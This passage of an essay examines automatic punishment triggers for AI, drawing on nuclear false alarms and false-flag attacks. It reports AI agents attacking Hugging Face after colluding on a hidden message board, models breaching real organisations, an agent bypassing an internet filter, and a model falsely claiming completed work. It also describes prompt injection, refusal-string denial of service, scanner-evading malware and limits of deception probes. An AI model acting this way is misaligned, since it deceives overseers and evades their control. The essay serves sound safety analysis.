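One way to start such a war would be to break into a warning system. *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a Chatham House study, points out that engineers first developed these systems in the early days of computing. According to CyberTalk (2018), the study identifies 13 weak points, including the links between command centres, the links from command stations to missiles, and the centres that analyse data. Professional Security reports that the study rates the likelihood of attempted attacks as "relatively high and increasing". NTI, an American organisation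 that works to reduce nuclear dangers, warns that commanders could face false warnings or lose trust in their ability to control their forces. However, a list of weak points does not establish how easily anyone could exploit them, and governments have good reason not to publish that information.

A leader's telephone or news feed is easier to reach than a radar. The Modern War Institute's *Artificial intelligence, autonomy, and the risk of catalytic nuclear war* describes a 2016 case in which a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister responded by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan also had nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (2020) counts six times between August 2017 and January 2018 when social media played a role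 in Asia-Pacific conflicts that could have turned nuclear.

More recent work concerns deepfakes, which are artificial recordings or images that imitate real people and events. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) argues that American warning systems are not ready for AI. *How AI-enabled corruption of the information environment* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2026) warns that synthetic content can shape early assessments and crisis briefings, and that a fake report of an unlikely event can in this way lead to a grave decision.

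A deepfake can raise analysts' estimate of the probability of an attack before any sensor sounds an alarm, even though it does not appear on radar. According to Bruce Blair, NORAD gave intelligence that an attack was likely as much weight as a sensor, so a convincing fake combined with one ordinary false alarm could have produced a high-confidence warning.

### The hoax call of 2008

The closest real case involved a phone call, not a deepfake. In November 2008 gunmen attacked Mumbai and killed 171 people, and India blamed Pakistani militants. On 28 November, while the attack was still under way, someone telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, introduced himself as India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action. Pakistan kept its air force on its highest alert for about 24 hours. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn broke the story a week later, and a diplomat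 who knew about the call told Reuters that the report was true.

Mukherjee said the call was a hoax and that he had last spoken to Zardari in May. But Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, said it had come from "a verified official phone number of the Indian Ministry of External Affairs", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, part of a series on leaked American cables, reports that the ministry may have inadvertently added to the confusion.

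In Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war*, unnamed investigators identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant held in a Pakistani jail. They said he had also called the army chief and had wanted to heighten tension between the two countries. If so, he was attempting to start a catalytic war from jail. But the claim rests on anonymous sources, and Newsline's *Omar Saeed Sheikh* reports that its writer was at first inclined to dismiss it as an absurd fantasy. There is good evidence that the call took place and that Pakistan went on alert, but not of who made the call or from where.

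If Mukherjee was telling the truth, Pakistan's check on the caller failed. Either the number was forged, or it was genuine and someone else was using the line. The caller also tried to reach the Secretary of State, Condoleezza Rice, but American officials had better checks and stopped him. Rice then telephoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had called Zardari. Calling back on a separate line is a strong defence, because an impostor usually cannot answer the minister's telephone.

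The forged threat also led Pakistan to send up fighter jets, according to Pakistani officials, and Indian radar might have detected them. If India had had a system that retaliated automatically against preparations for an attack, the hoaxer could have set it off without tampering with an Indian sensor, because the jets it detected would have been real.

### The false tweet of 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, an American news agency. At 1:07 p.m. they falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell about 1 per cent, from 14,697 at 1:08 to 14,549 at 1:10, according to Silverstein's *Associated Press Twitter Account Suspended after Hacking* (2013). By 1:13 it had largely recovered. Oil prices and bond yields also dipped.

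Estimates of the loss depend on which companies they include. Reuters, as reported by KQED, put the fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, at $136.5 billion. MIT Technology Review's *More Reasons to Clean Up Tweets* (2013) estimated $180 billion by taking 1 per cent of the value of all American companies. Both figures measure a brief fall in market prices. People who sold near the bottom had lasting losses, and those who bought from them gained. Anyone who knew about the tweet in advance could have profited in the same way.

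The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's president, claimed responsibility. It is less clear how much of the fall automated trading caused. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Scientific American's *Twitter twaddle and the psychology of crying screaming wolf*, news-scanning programs had treated the tweet as genuine. Daily Maverick reported that some traders blamed automatic trading for both the fall and the recovery. A fall of this size within two minutes makes that plausible, but people can also sell quickly on such news.

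The Associated Press (2013) released its correction at 1:12, when the market had already stopped falling, so the correction can explain only part of the recovery, although MIT Technology Review credits it with restoring the market. The fall may have stopped because of other denials, or because traders noticed that no one else was reporting an explosion.

A program that waited five minutes before selling would have received the agency's correction in time, but waiting also means losing to faster traders whenever the news is true. Under launch on warning, delay does even more harm when the alarm is real. An AI developer can often safely wait longer if it first pauses the suspected model.

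Requiring signatures would have helped only if the hackers could not use the signing key. If the news agency had kept its key separate from its Twitter login, the hackers could not have signed the false tweet, and programs could have ignored it. But the tweet would have carried a valid signature if the account signed every post automatically. Signatures also do not make a message true. In June 1980 NORAD's own equipment sent the false missile counts, so signing them would only have made them look more trustworthy.

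### Forging the culprit

Attackers rarely identify themselves, so investigators have to rely on clues, which others can copy. The Olympic Destroyer malware, which disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, contained several layers of false clues. Within days, research teams had found features that they associated with groups in China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. The resemblance to the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group, was particularly strong.

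Part of this likeness was in the Rich header, a hidden record in a program file of the tools used to build it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that this record did not match the rest of the program, and concluded on the company's research site, Securelist, that the program's makers had deliberately copied it from Lazarus's software. They could not fully explain the motive. Some of the attackers' methods resembled those of a Russian-speaking group, but Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* called the attribution an open question. American officials later blamed Russian military intelligence. The forgery is well established on technical grounds, but the public case against Russia depends more on government statements.

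A system that automatically identified attackers by such fingerprints would probably have named North Korea. Kaspersky's researchers exposed the forgery only because its makers left an inconsistency that a more careful forger might avoid. Cisco Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer?* explains that even a genuine match can mislead, because separate groups may use code from the same source.

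Each successful forgery also makes later clues less reliable. Suppose Lazarus leaves a certain fingerprint in all of its attacks, and other groups copy it in a tenth of theirs. By Bayes' rule, finding the fingerprint then multiplies the odds that Lazarus is guilty by at most ten, however accurate the fingerprint matching is.

The reported American programme MonsterMind would have combined this weakness with automatic retaliation. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, described it to Bamford (2014) in *Edward Snowden the Most Wanted Man in the World*. The software was to scan internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack, block the attack and fire back without human involvement. Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he told Bamford, "and then we end up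 shooting back at a Russian hospital". According to NDTV, he also feared an accidental war.

The public account of MonsterMind comes from Snowden, so it is uncertain whether the programme ever ran or how it would have chosen targets. His objection, that an attacker could work through a hospital's computer and draw retaliation against it, does not depend on those details. The data packets would really come from that computer, and every sensor could correctly report this. Investigators would usually have to examine the computer to find out who controlled it, which takes time that an instant response does not allow.

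Blocking the traffic stops the attack whoever is behind it and does little harm to a hospital whose computer the attacker has misused. A defender can therefore automate blocking with much less risk than retaliation, and leave retaliation until someone has identified the culprit.

### Silence as evidence

A dead-man trigger treats silence as evidence of an attack, so an outsider can provoke it by cutting a signal, without forging any evidence. Perimeter reduced this danger by also requiring signs of an explosion and by waiting before it acted, but an attacker able to keep the lines closed could have outlasted the delay. Additional lines help only if they are really separate, and the Strategic Air Command's lines were not in 1961.

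Suppose an AI developer requires each model to report to a monitor every minute and cuts the power to any model that stops reporting. The rule makes some sense, because a model trying to escape might first disable its monitor. But an outsider could also stop a well-behaved model's reports by blocking the network or crashing the model.

An attacker can stop a model by setting off its safeguards, the automatic filters that halt it when its input or output looks dangerous. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could use false positives in these filters to block legitimate requests. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable to its users.

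In a March blog post, *The Refusal String Attack*, clawtom (2026) describes a real case involving an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks. The agent's scheduled runs included fetching its own Wikipedia talk page, where someone had posted a publicly documented test phrase that made Anthropic's Claude models stop immediately. Every time the agent fetched the page, its session ended. The vandal needed only the ability to edit a public page. The account is self-reported, but a summary by zabuqasem, in *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* describes the same behaviour and notes that Anthropic has since fixed it. Before the fix, the phrase could keep blocking requests as long as it remained in the conversation history. If the developer in the example had been monitoring this agent for silence, the vandal could have had it shut down on suspicion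 of having escaped.

In June 2026 criminals used a similar method to block the monitor instead of the accused. The security company JFrog found malware that began with text about weapons, apparently to make AI scanners refuse to read the rest of the file. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave one such file to several models. Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis in every configuration he tried, and Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and identified the malware.

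Some of the blocked models had already begun to describe the suspicious code when the safeguard erased their answers. Cohen tested a single file, and he expects the results to change as companies adjust their safeguards. According to an article quoted in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026), conventional scanners, which match known patterns or observe what a program does, still detect the malware easily.

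Cohen recommends treating a refusal as no result and passing the file to another scanner or a person. The same rule suits automatic punishment. If the owner treats silence as innocence, an offender can escape by silencing the monitor, but if the owner treats it as guilt, an outsider can get anyone punished by silencing them. Checking through another channel avoids both errors, but silence then no longer triggers punishment automatically.

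### Real violations with the wrong culprit

An outsider can also make an AI agent break a rule by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. This is called indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. The outsider does not need access to the model or its monitor.

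In 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed to make agents based on 22 models break their rules. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 62,000 times. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct requests 5.7 per cent. For prohibited actions, the rates were 36.8 per cent and 4.2 per cent. The overall rates evidently do not count every attempt, since 62,000 successes are about 3 per cent of 1.8 million.

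A later contest tested only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

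Developers say their newer models resist better. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls the model significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows figures for three Claude models, taken from the system cards (safety documents) that Anthropic publishes with each model. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the others.

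| Test | Model | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical desktop, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical desktop, no safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% |
| Graphical desktop, with safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 57.1% |
| Restricted coding environment | Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 | 0% |
| General test by the security firm Gray Swan | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% |
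| General test by the security firm Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Web browser, 129 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | Not stated | 0% |

The tests differ too much to show a trend, but the results for Opus 4.6 show how much persistence and surroundings matter. If its safeguards failed against a determined outsider 57 per cent of the time, and the punishment could happen only once, the largest temptation deterred in the earlier example would fall from 85 to about 36. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is encouraging, but by the 3/n rule the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent. That limit applies only to attacks like those tested, and a spoofer would look for others.

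Real attackers may also succeed less often than these figures suggest. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the agent's conversation and told them exactly which harmful action to aim for, so they describe their rates as an upper bound. But attacks do seem to happen outside contests. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that a security company found a planted instruction file on a customer's computer. The company, which has an interest in publicising such threats, says it stopped the attack before it did serious damage.

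A successful injection causes a real violation. If an attacker plants text instructing an agent to copy confidential files to an outside server, and the agent does so, the network monitor correctly records the transfer and a second, independent sensor confirms it. If every agent signs its actions with its own key, the signature is also valid. Proof-based triggers, which nearly eliminated false alarms on Ethereum, would therefore punish the agent, even though whoever wrote the text is responsible.

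The agent can even appear to have acted deliberately. To succeed in the 2026 contest, an attack usually had to make the agent both carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. An investigator who saw only the action and the answer would find that the model had broken a rule and covered it up, as a model pursuing its own aims might.

The agent's punishment may be only a side effect of what the outsider wants. A thief who uses an agent to steal data wants the data, but also benefits if an automatic system then deletes the agent, because the deletion removes evidence of the theft. A competitor might act solely to get the agent punished, and so might another AI system that can write to a document or message board the agent reads.

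To find the real culprit, an owner has to examine what the agent read before it acted. The owner could rerun the agent from the same starting point, with and without the suspicious text. If it breaks the rule only when the text is present, the text probably caused the violation. A single rerun would not be enough, because many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. For Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If an attack works half the time and the runs are independent, five reruns with the text have about a 97 per cent chance of reproducing the violation at least once.

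Such a test takes time, and the owner should keep the agent paused until it is done, because an agent following a thief's orders is dangerous whoever is to blame. Punishing the agent would deter nobody, because the thief loses nothing. A model that meant to break a rule could also abuse the test by first planting hostile text in its own files and later blaming that text for the violation. An owner who accepted every such excuse would miss real violations, so the owner needs to store records of what the agent read where the agent cannot change them.

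### How much of the trigger to publish

A secret trigger is harder to forge, because an outsider who does not know which sensors a system uses cannot easily imitate their readings. But a threat cannot deter anyone who has not heard of it. An owner can partly resolve this conflict by announcing the forbidden act and the punishment while keeping secret the sensors, the confirmation required and the waiting time. Cryptographers do something similar when they publish an encryption method and keep only the key secret.

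Partial secrecy also weakens deterrence. The accused has little reason to comply unless it believes that the system detects most violations and rarely punishes the innocent. If the owner hides how the trigger works, the accused cannot check either claim. Showing the design to a trusted inspector might help, though the inspector would then become a target for anyone seeking the design.

It is also hard to hide what sets off a trigger once people can experiment with it. Anthropic published its test phrase, and a vandal then used it to stop an agent. The malware makers did not need a published phrase, because anyone can learn which subjects a safeguard refuses by trying a few. Outsiders could learn less from a trigger that has rarely fired, but its owner would also have less evidence that it works.

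Secrecy protects least against provocation. Someone who wants to get an AI model punished by provoking it into a real violation needs to know only which act is forbidden, and the owner has to publish that for the threat to deter.

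## How often automatic punishment of AI would fire wrongly

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often an automatic retaliation system aimed at AI would punish an innocent system. Researchers who build detectors for deceptive AI measure the detectors' errors but seldom discuss punishment, and people who write about emergency shutdowns or threats between states give no error rates. Any estimate has to combine these two bodies of work, so it can only be rough.

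If a large AI company used the detectors tested so far to trigger punishment automatically, it would punish thousands of innocent agents a day. But in the best-known incidents of 2026, the AI systems had done something a trigger might cover, and it took days or months to discover this.

### Possible triggers

An owner could set the punishment to trigger when the model takes a forbidden action, when a detector flags its internal states, or when it fails a planted test, in which staff give it an apparent chance to break a rule.

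| Trigger | How it could punish the innocent | How it could miss the guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Someone had authorised the action, or a faulty setup caused it | The agent uses a route that nobody thought to forbid |
| Detector of internal states | The model is playing a role, or has orders to deceive but does not carry them out | The model has learned a false answer without registering it as false |
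| Planted test | The model treats the test as fiction | The model recognises the test and behaves well until it is over |

Forbidden actions are the easiest to verify, as Ethereum's slashing rules show, but whether an action is forbidden often depends on context. For example, a company may ask an agent to break into the company's network to find weaknesses, but the same commands are a crime if the agent sends them to someone else's network.

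Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose seven warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. They intend the list for monitoring, and few of the signs would work as automatic triggers. Server logs can show that an agent used a computer without permission, but scheming depends on what the agent was trying to do, and drift is a change over time rather than a single act. Their warning scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, mostly measures how widespread the signs are, so a high level would be weak evidence against any particular agent.

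Planted tests have a different problem, which is that models often find them unconvincing. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, showed Google's models the instructions used in MASK, an honesty test, and asked whether they would expect to see them in real use. Larger and newer models generally found most of the instructions implausible. When asked who would write them, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that recognizes a test may behave well until the test ends, or it may play along and tell a lie it does not expect anyone to believe.

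### Reading a model's internal states

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in activations, such as the one that appears when the model states something it has reason to think is false. Probes are attractive as triggers because they do not rely on the model's written output.

The best-known early result is from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which reported a detection rate of at least 96 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2 per cent.

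Cooney and colleagues also tested whether detectors that work on models told to lie still work on models that learned to lie in training. They trained 13 models to hide something. One assumed that every user was a woman, chose its French grammar to match, and denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers confirmed the hidden belief by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

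They report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of innocent cases that the detector correctly clears. Guessing scores 0.5. In the notation used earlier,

balanced accuracy = (d + 1 − f) / 2

so d − f, which determines how much a threat deters, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. When models had orders to lie, the detectors that did not read the chain of thought had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. With a penalty of 100, a score of 0.85 would deter temptations of up to 70. On the models trained to lie, the same kinds of detector scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The best of them would deter temptations of up to 30. The worst would deter nothing, however heavy the penalty, because honest and lying models would run the same risk.

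Another language model that read the chain of thought did better, scoring 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose hidden beliefs were visible there. The method also fails if a model stops writing down its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors "cannot support high-confidence claims about model beliefs".

More recent results are better. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained larger probes on about 153,000 transcripts. After each step an agent took, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's readings for the answers "No" and "Yes". In one set of tests, where some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task, the strongest probe had an AUROC of 98.7 per cent. This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen guilty step as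 more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of the models that Cooney's team had trained, and on one of their own. AUROC was above 90 per cent for five of the eight models, but only 63 per cent for the worst. This is much more encouraging than the earlier result, though the two measures are not directly comparable. AUROC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, whereas an automatic trigger must use a single threshold.

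Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with users of the free version. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the probe flagged 94 per cent of the model's denials to business customers but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users. They suggest that the model does not "believe" it has the goal while it is serving free users. An owner who checked the model only in that setting would probably conclude that it had no hidden goal.

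In the agent tests, the researchers also set the 1 per cent threshold using the same data they used to measure detection, so it could produce many more false alarms in real use. They acknowledge that "false positives may be a challenge for realistic deployments".

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) gives two reasons why automatic punishment could fire wrongly. Probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes in wording, although adding four writing styles to the training data largely fixed this. The probes also responded to instructions to deceive even when the model's answer was correct. Such a probe could help find suspicious instructions, but a trigger built on it might punish a model that was told to lie but answered truthfully.

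### False alarms over a whole task

A low error rate per check can still produce a high error rate per task. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or sorting email, under pressure from faulty tools, search limits or conflicting orders. In one job, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search allowance and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

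Zhang and colleagues then fed transcripts of such runs to a second model and trained probes on that model's activations. They set the alarm threshold by the share of innocent turns (steps in the agent's work) that raised an alarm, f. But a run averages 16 turns, and any of them can raise a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest run of that length raises at least one is 1 − (1 − f)¹⁶. The table shows the results of this formula for their probe for false statements, with a penalty of 100.

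| False-positive rate per turn | Dishonest runs caught | Honest runs flagged | Largest temptation deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 15% | 4 |
| 2% | 56.8% | 28% | 29 |
| 5% | 100% | 56% | 44 |

The setting that deters best would punish more than half of the honest runs, while the strictest setting would spare most of them but deter almost nothing.

The independence assumption probably makes these figures too pessimistic, because whatever makes one turn look suspicious may affect the rest of the run. If false alarms instead hit either every turn of a run or none, only 1, 2 or 5 per cent of honest runs would be flagged, and the threat would deter temptations of up to 18, 55 or 95. The true values are presumably between the two sets of figures. The detection rates are also uncertain because the sample includes only 37 dishonest runs.

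### Are the labels right?

Nobody can measure a false-positive rate without knowing which cases are innocent. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack reliable examples of strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. One of the three, Bilal Chughtai, also worked on the 2025 probe study, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the method. They describe three ways to mislabel a model as deceptive:

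- **Reflex.** One model learned to summarise loan applications in training that rewarded bias against certain nationalities and penalised any mention of nationality. It described the disfavoured applicants more critically. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit that training had reinforced.
- **Role-play.** In a MASK scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who lies to the president about a security breach. It added stage directions about the character's posture and voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction.
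- **Changed belief.** When its instructions stated that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, Gemini usually kept to this even under questioning. It may have been convinced, in which case it was mistaken and not lying.

If researchers label role-play as deception, they will count a probe's flag on it as correct, even though punishing the model would be wrong. The published false-positive rate would then be too low. It can also be too high, if researchers label a deceptive answer honest and count a correct alarm as false.

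Zhang and colleagues count any report that materially misleads the user, given what the agent had seen and done, whether or not the agent meant to mislead. This treats careless agents the same as scheming ones, as Ethereum's rules do. The judge was a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was also one of the nine models tested.

Even a small number of wrong labels makes very low error rates impossible to confirm. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels in their training data are wrong. If a test set had the same share of wrong labels, they could outnumber the false alarms from a detector with a 0.01 per cent false-positive rate by more than 70 to one.

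### A fleet of 30,000 agents

In September 2026 Anthropic reported 30,000 agents on one of its internal platforms. Suppose a monitor checks each agent ten times a day, for a total of 300,000 daily checks. If nearly all the agents are innocent and errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| False-positive rate per check | Wrongful punishments per day | Time until half of the innocent agents have been punished |
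|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 7 days |
| 0.1% | 300 | 69 days |
| 0.01% | 30 | 1.9 years |

At the 1 per cent rate, the monitor would raise about as many false alarms in 15 days as the roughly 44,000 fraud findings that Michigan reversed. Wrongful punishments would fall to one a year only if the false-positive rate were about one in 110 million. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate was this low would take three years without a false alarm.

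The share of punishments that are deserved depends on how common real violations are. If one check in 10,000 involves deception and the probe catches 73.2 per cent of cases, it would catch about 22 violations a day alongside the 3,000 false alarms, so fewer than one punishment in 100 would be deserved. A false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent would raise that share to about 42 per cent if the probe still caught as many violations. This is doubtful, because in Zhang and colleagues' figures, halving the false-positive rate from 2 to 1 per cent cut detections by two-thirds.

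Their study also gives an idea of how much base rates differ between models. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro misled the user in 114 of the 459 runs that the judge could decide, GPT-6 Astra in 7 of 405, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472. If the 2 per cent setting in the table worked equally well on all three, about 40 per cent of alarms about Gemini would be real, compared with about 3.5 per cent for Astra and at most about 1.3 per cent for Opus 5. The tests were designed to provoke dishonesty, so the shares would probably be lower in ordinary work.

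A second check could reduce false alarms. The owner could also require a suspicious entry in the server logs before punishing an agent. If the log check wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent cases, independently of the probe, both checks would wrongly flag the same case only 30 times a day. Faults that affect both checks would raise this number, and a single bad update could get all 30,000 agents punished in one day.

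### The incidents of 2026

On 11–13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had been taking part in a test of hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another.

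METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in four days before the culprit was confirmed, so a system that retaliated automatically on disclosure would have acted without a confirmed culprit. If OpenAI had shut down all 1,200 agents once it knew, about 500 of them, or 42 per cent, would have been punished for an attack they had not joined. Collective punishment also deters poorly, because an agent gains little by staying out of an attack.

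A trigger inside OpenAI might have fired earlier if it had reacted to any message between agents that were supposed to be isolated. Such messages would have been a good reason to stop the test but a weaker reason to punish the agents, because they also show that OpenAI's barriers had failed. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test was scored. Shutdown may not be much of a threat to agents whose work ends with the test anyway.

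Anthropic's incidents raise more doubt about who is to blame. On 30 July the company disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

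A trigger that reacted to break-ins would have correctly detected a breach, but whether the models deserved punishment depends on what they could have known. A model that attacks a real company because its test environment wrongly presents the company as a practice target is acting on its operators' mistake, and is less to blame than one that notices the target is real and carries on. Only an investigation of what the model saw and how it reasoned could distinguish the two cases.

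In a third case, AI access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, came to light only months later. An automatic trigger cannot respond to an act that its sensors miss. By the time someone discovers the act, the company may have replaced the model responsible, and punishing its successor would again hit the wrong party.

In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). Stopping the run limited the harm without anyone first having to decide whether the agent was to blame.

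Late detection was therefore at least as serious a problem in these cases as the risk of a false alarm. However, these incidents cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because the public record is biased. A company has to explain a break-in at another organisation, but it has little reason to announce that a monitor wrongly flagged a harmless agent.

### Sabotage between states

Governments could aim similar threats at one another's AI projects, and a false alarm might then start a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that saw a rival close to an overwhelming lead in AI would sabotage the rival's project, and the prospect of sabotage would discourage both from seeking such a lead. The attacks could begin covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks,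 strikes on data centres and eventually attacks on unrelated targets. Hendrycks's example of a red line that would provoke sabotage is thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people.

MAIM leaves the decision to governments, so it is not automatic retaliation. But its critics mainly object that the trigger is unreliable, and automation would make this worse. *Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that gives its author's views and not the institute's, argues that the red line is too vague and too hard to monitor. AI takes over research gradually, so a rival could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A model built for ordinary programming may also turn out to be good at AI research. Developers often cannot predict this themselves, and a foreign government would have to judge it from outside.

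According to the essay, the proposed remedy is also circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state does not know when to carry out the threat. Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If delay is not enough to deter rivals, states would have to threaten wider attacks, which carry a greater risk of escalation.

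Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, concede that poor visibility could lead states to escalate too early or by mistake. They reply that this danger comes from the race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and would exist even without MAIM. In their view, inspections and agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They expect the move from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to check.

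Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and laws often rely on words such as "reasonable". This is a fair defence of threats that people carry out, since people can interpret a vague standard, but a machine needs an exact condition. An automatic version of MAIM could not keep this ambiguity, so MIRI's objection that nobody knows where to draw the line would apply in full.

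They also reply that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because fear of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody could later prove who was responsible. But the saboteur still has to be right about the project it attacks. If it destroys an ordinary data centre by mistake and leaves no trace, the victim may retaliate against the wrong country.

The MIRI essay argues for drawing red lines much earlier, at points such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for the most capable AI. These activities are easier to observe, so false alarms should be rarer. But such early red lines would also block many harmless uses of AI.

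### Automatic interruption and human escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automating only measures that people can quickly undo. These circuit-breakers work like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. Escalation needs human authorisation at each step, and each measure stays in place until someone has verified that the danger is over.

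Gruetzemacher ranks the measures by severity. The mildest affect at most one data centre, the next restrict networks or computing power more widely, and the most severe shut down critical infrastructure such as the power supply, possibly harming billions of people. Because a false alarm would do so much damage, Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for the most severe measures. The one exception is when people can no longer contain the AI themselves, in which case a circuit-breaker with an extremely high threshold might be useful. Perimeter was likewise meant to act when the leadership could not.

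In the fleet example, false alarms would do little harm if they only interrupted an agent. If each of the 3,000 daily false alarms paused an agent for ten minutes, the fleet would lose 500 of its 720,000 working hours a day, or less than 0.1 per cent. With one violation in 10,000 checks and a detection rate of 73.2 per cent, there are about 137 false alarms for every real one. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if missing a violation is more than about 137 times as bad as pausing an agent unnecessarily, which is easy to believe when the violation is a model escaping.

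Human review takes more work. If someone spent ten minutes on each alarm, the company would need more than 60 people working eight-hour days. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, one person could review them all. A better detector is therefore valuable even if the automatic response is mild.

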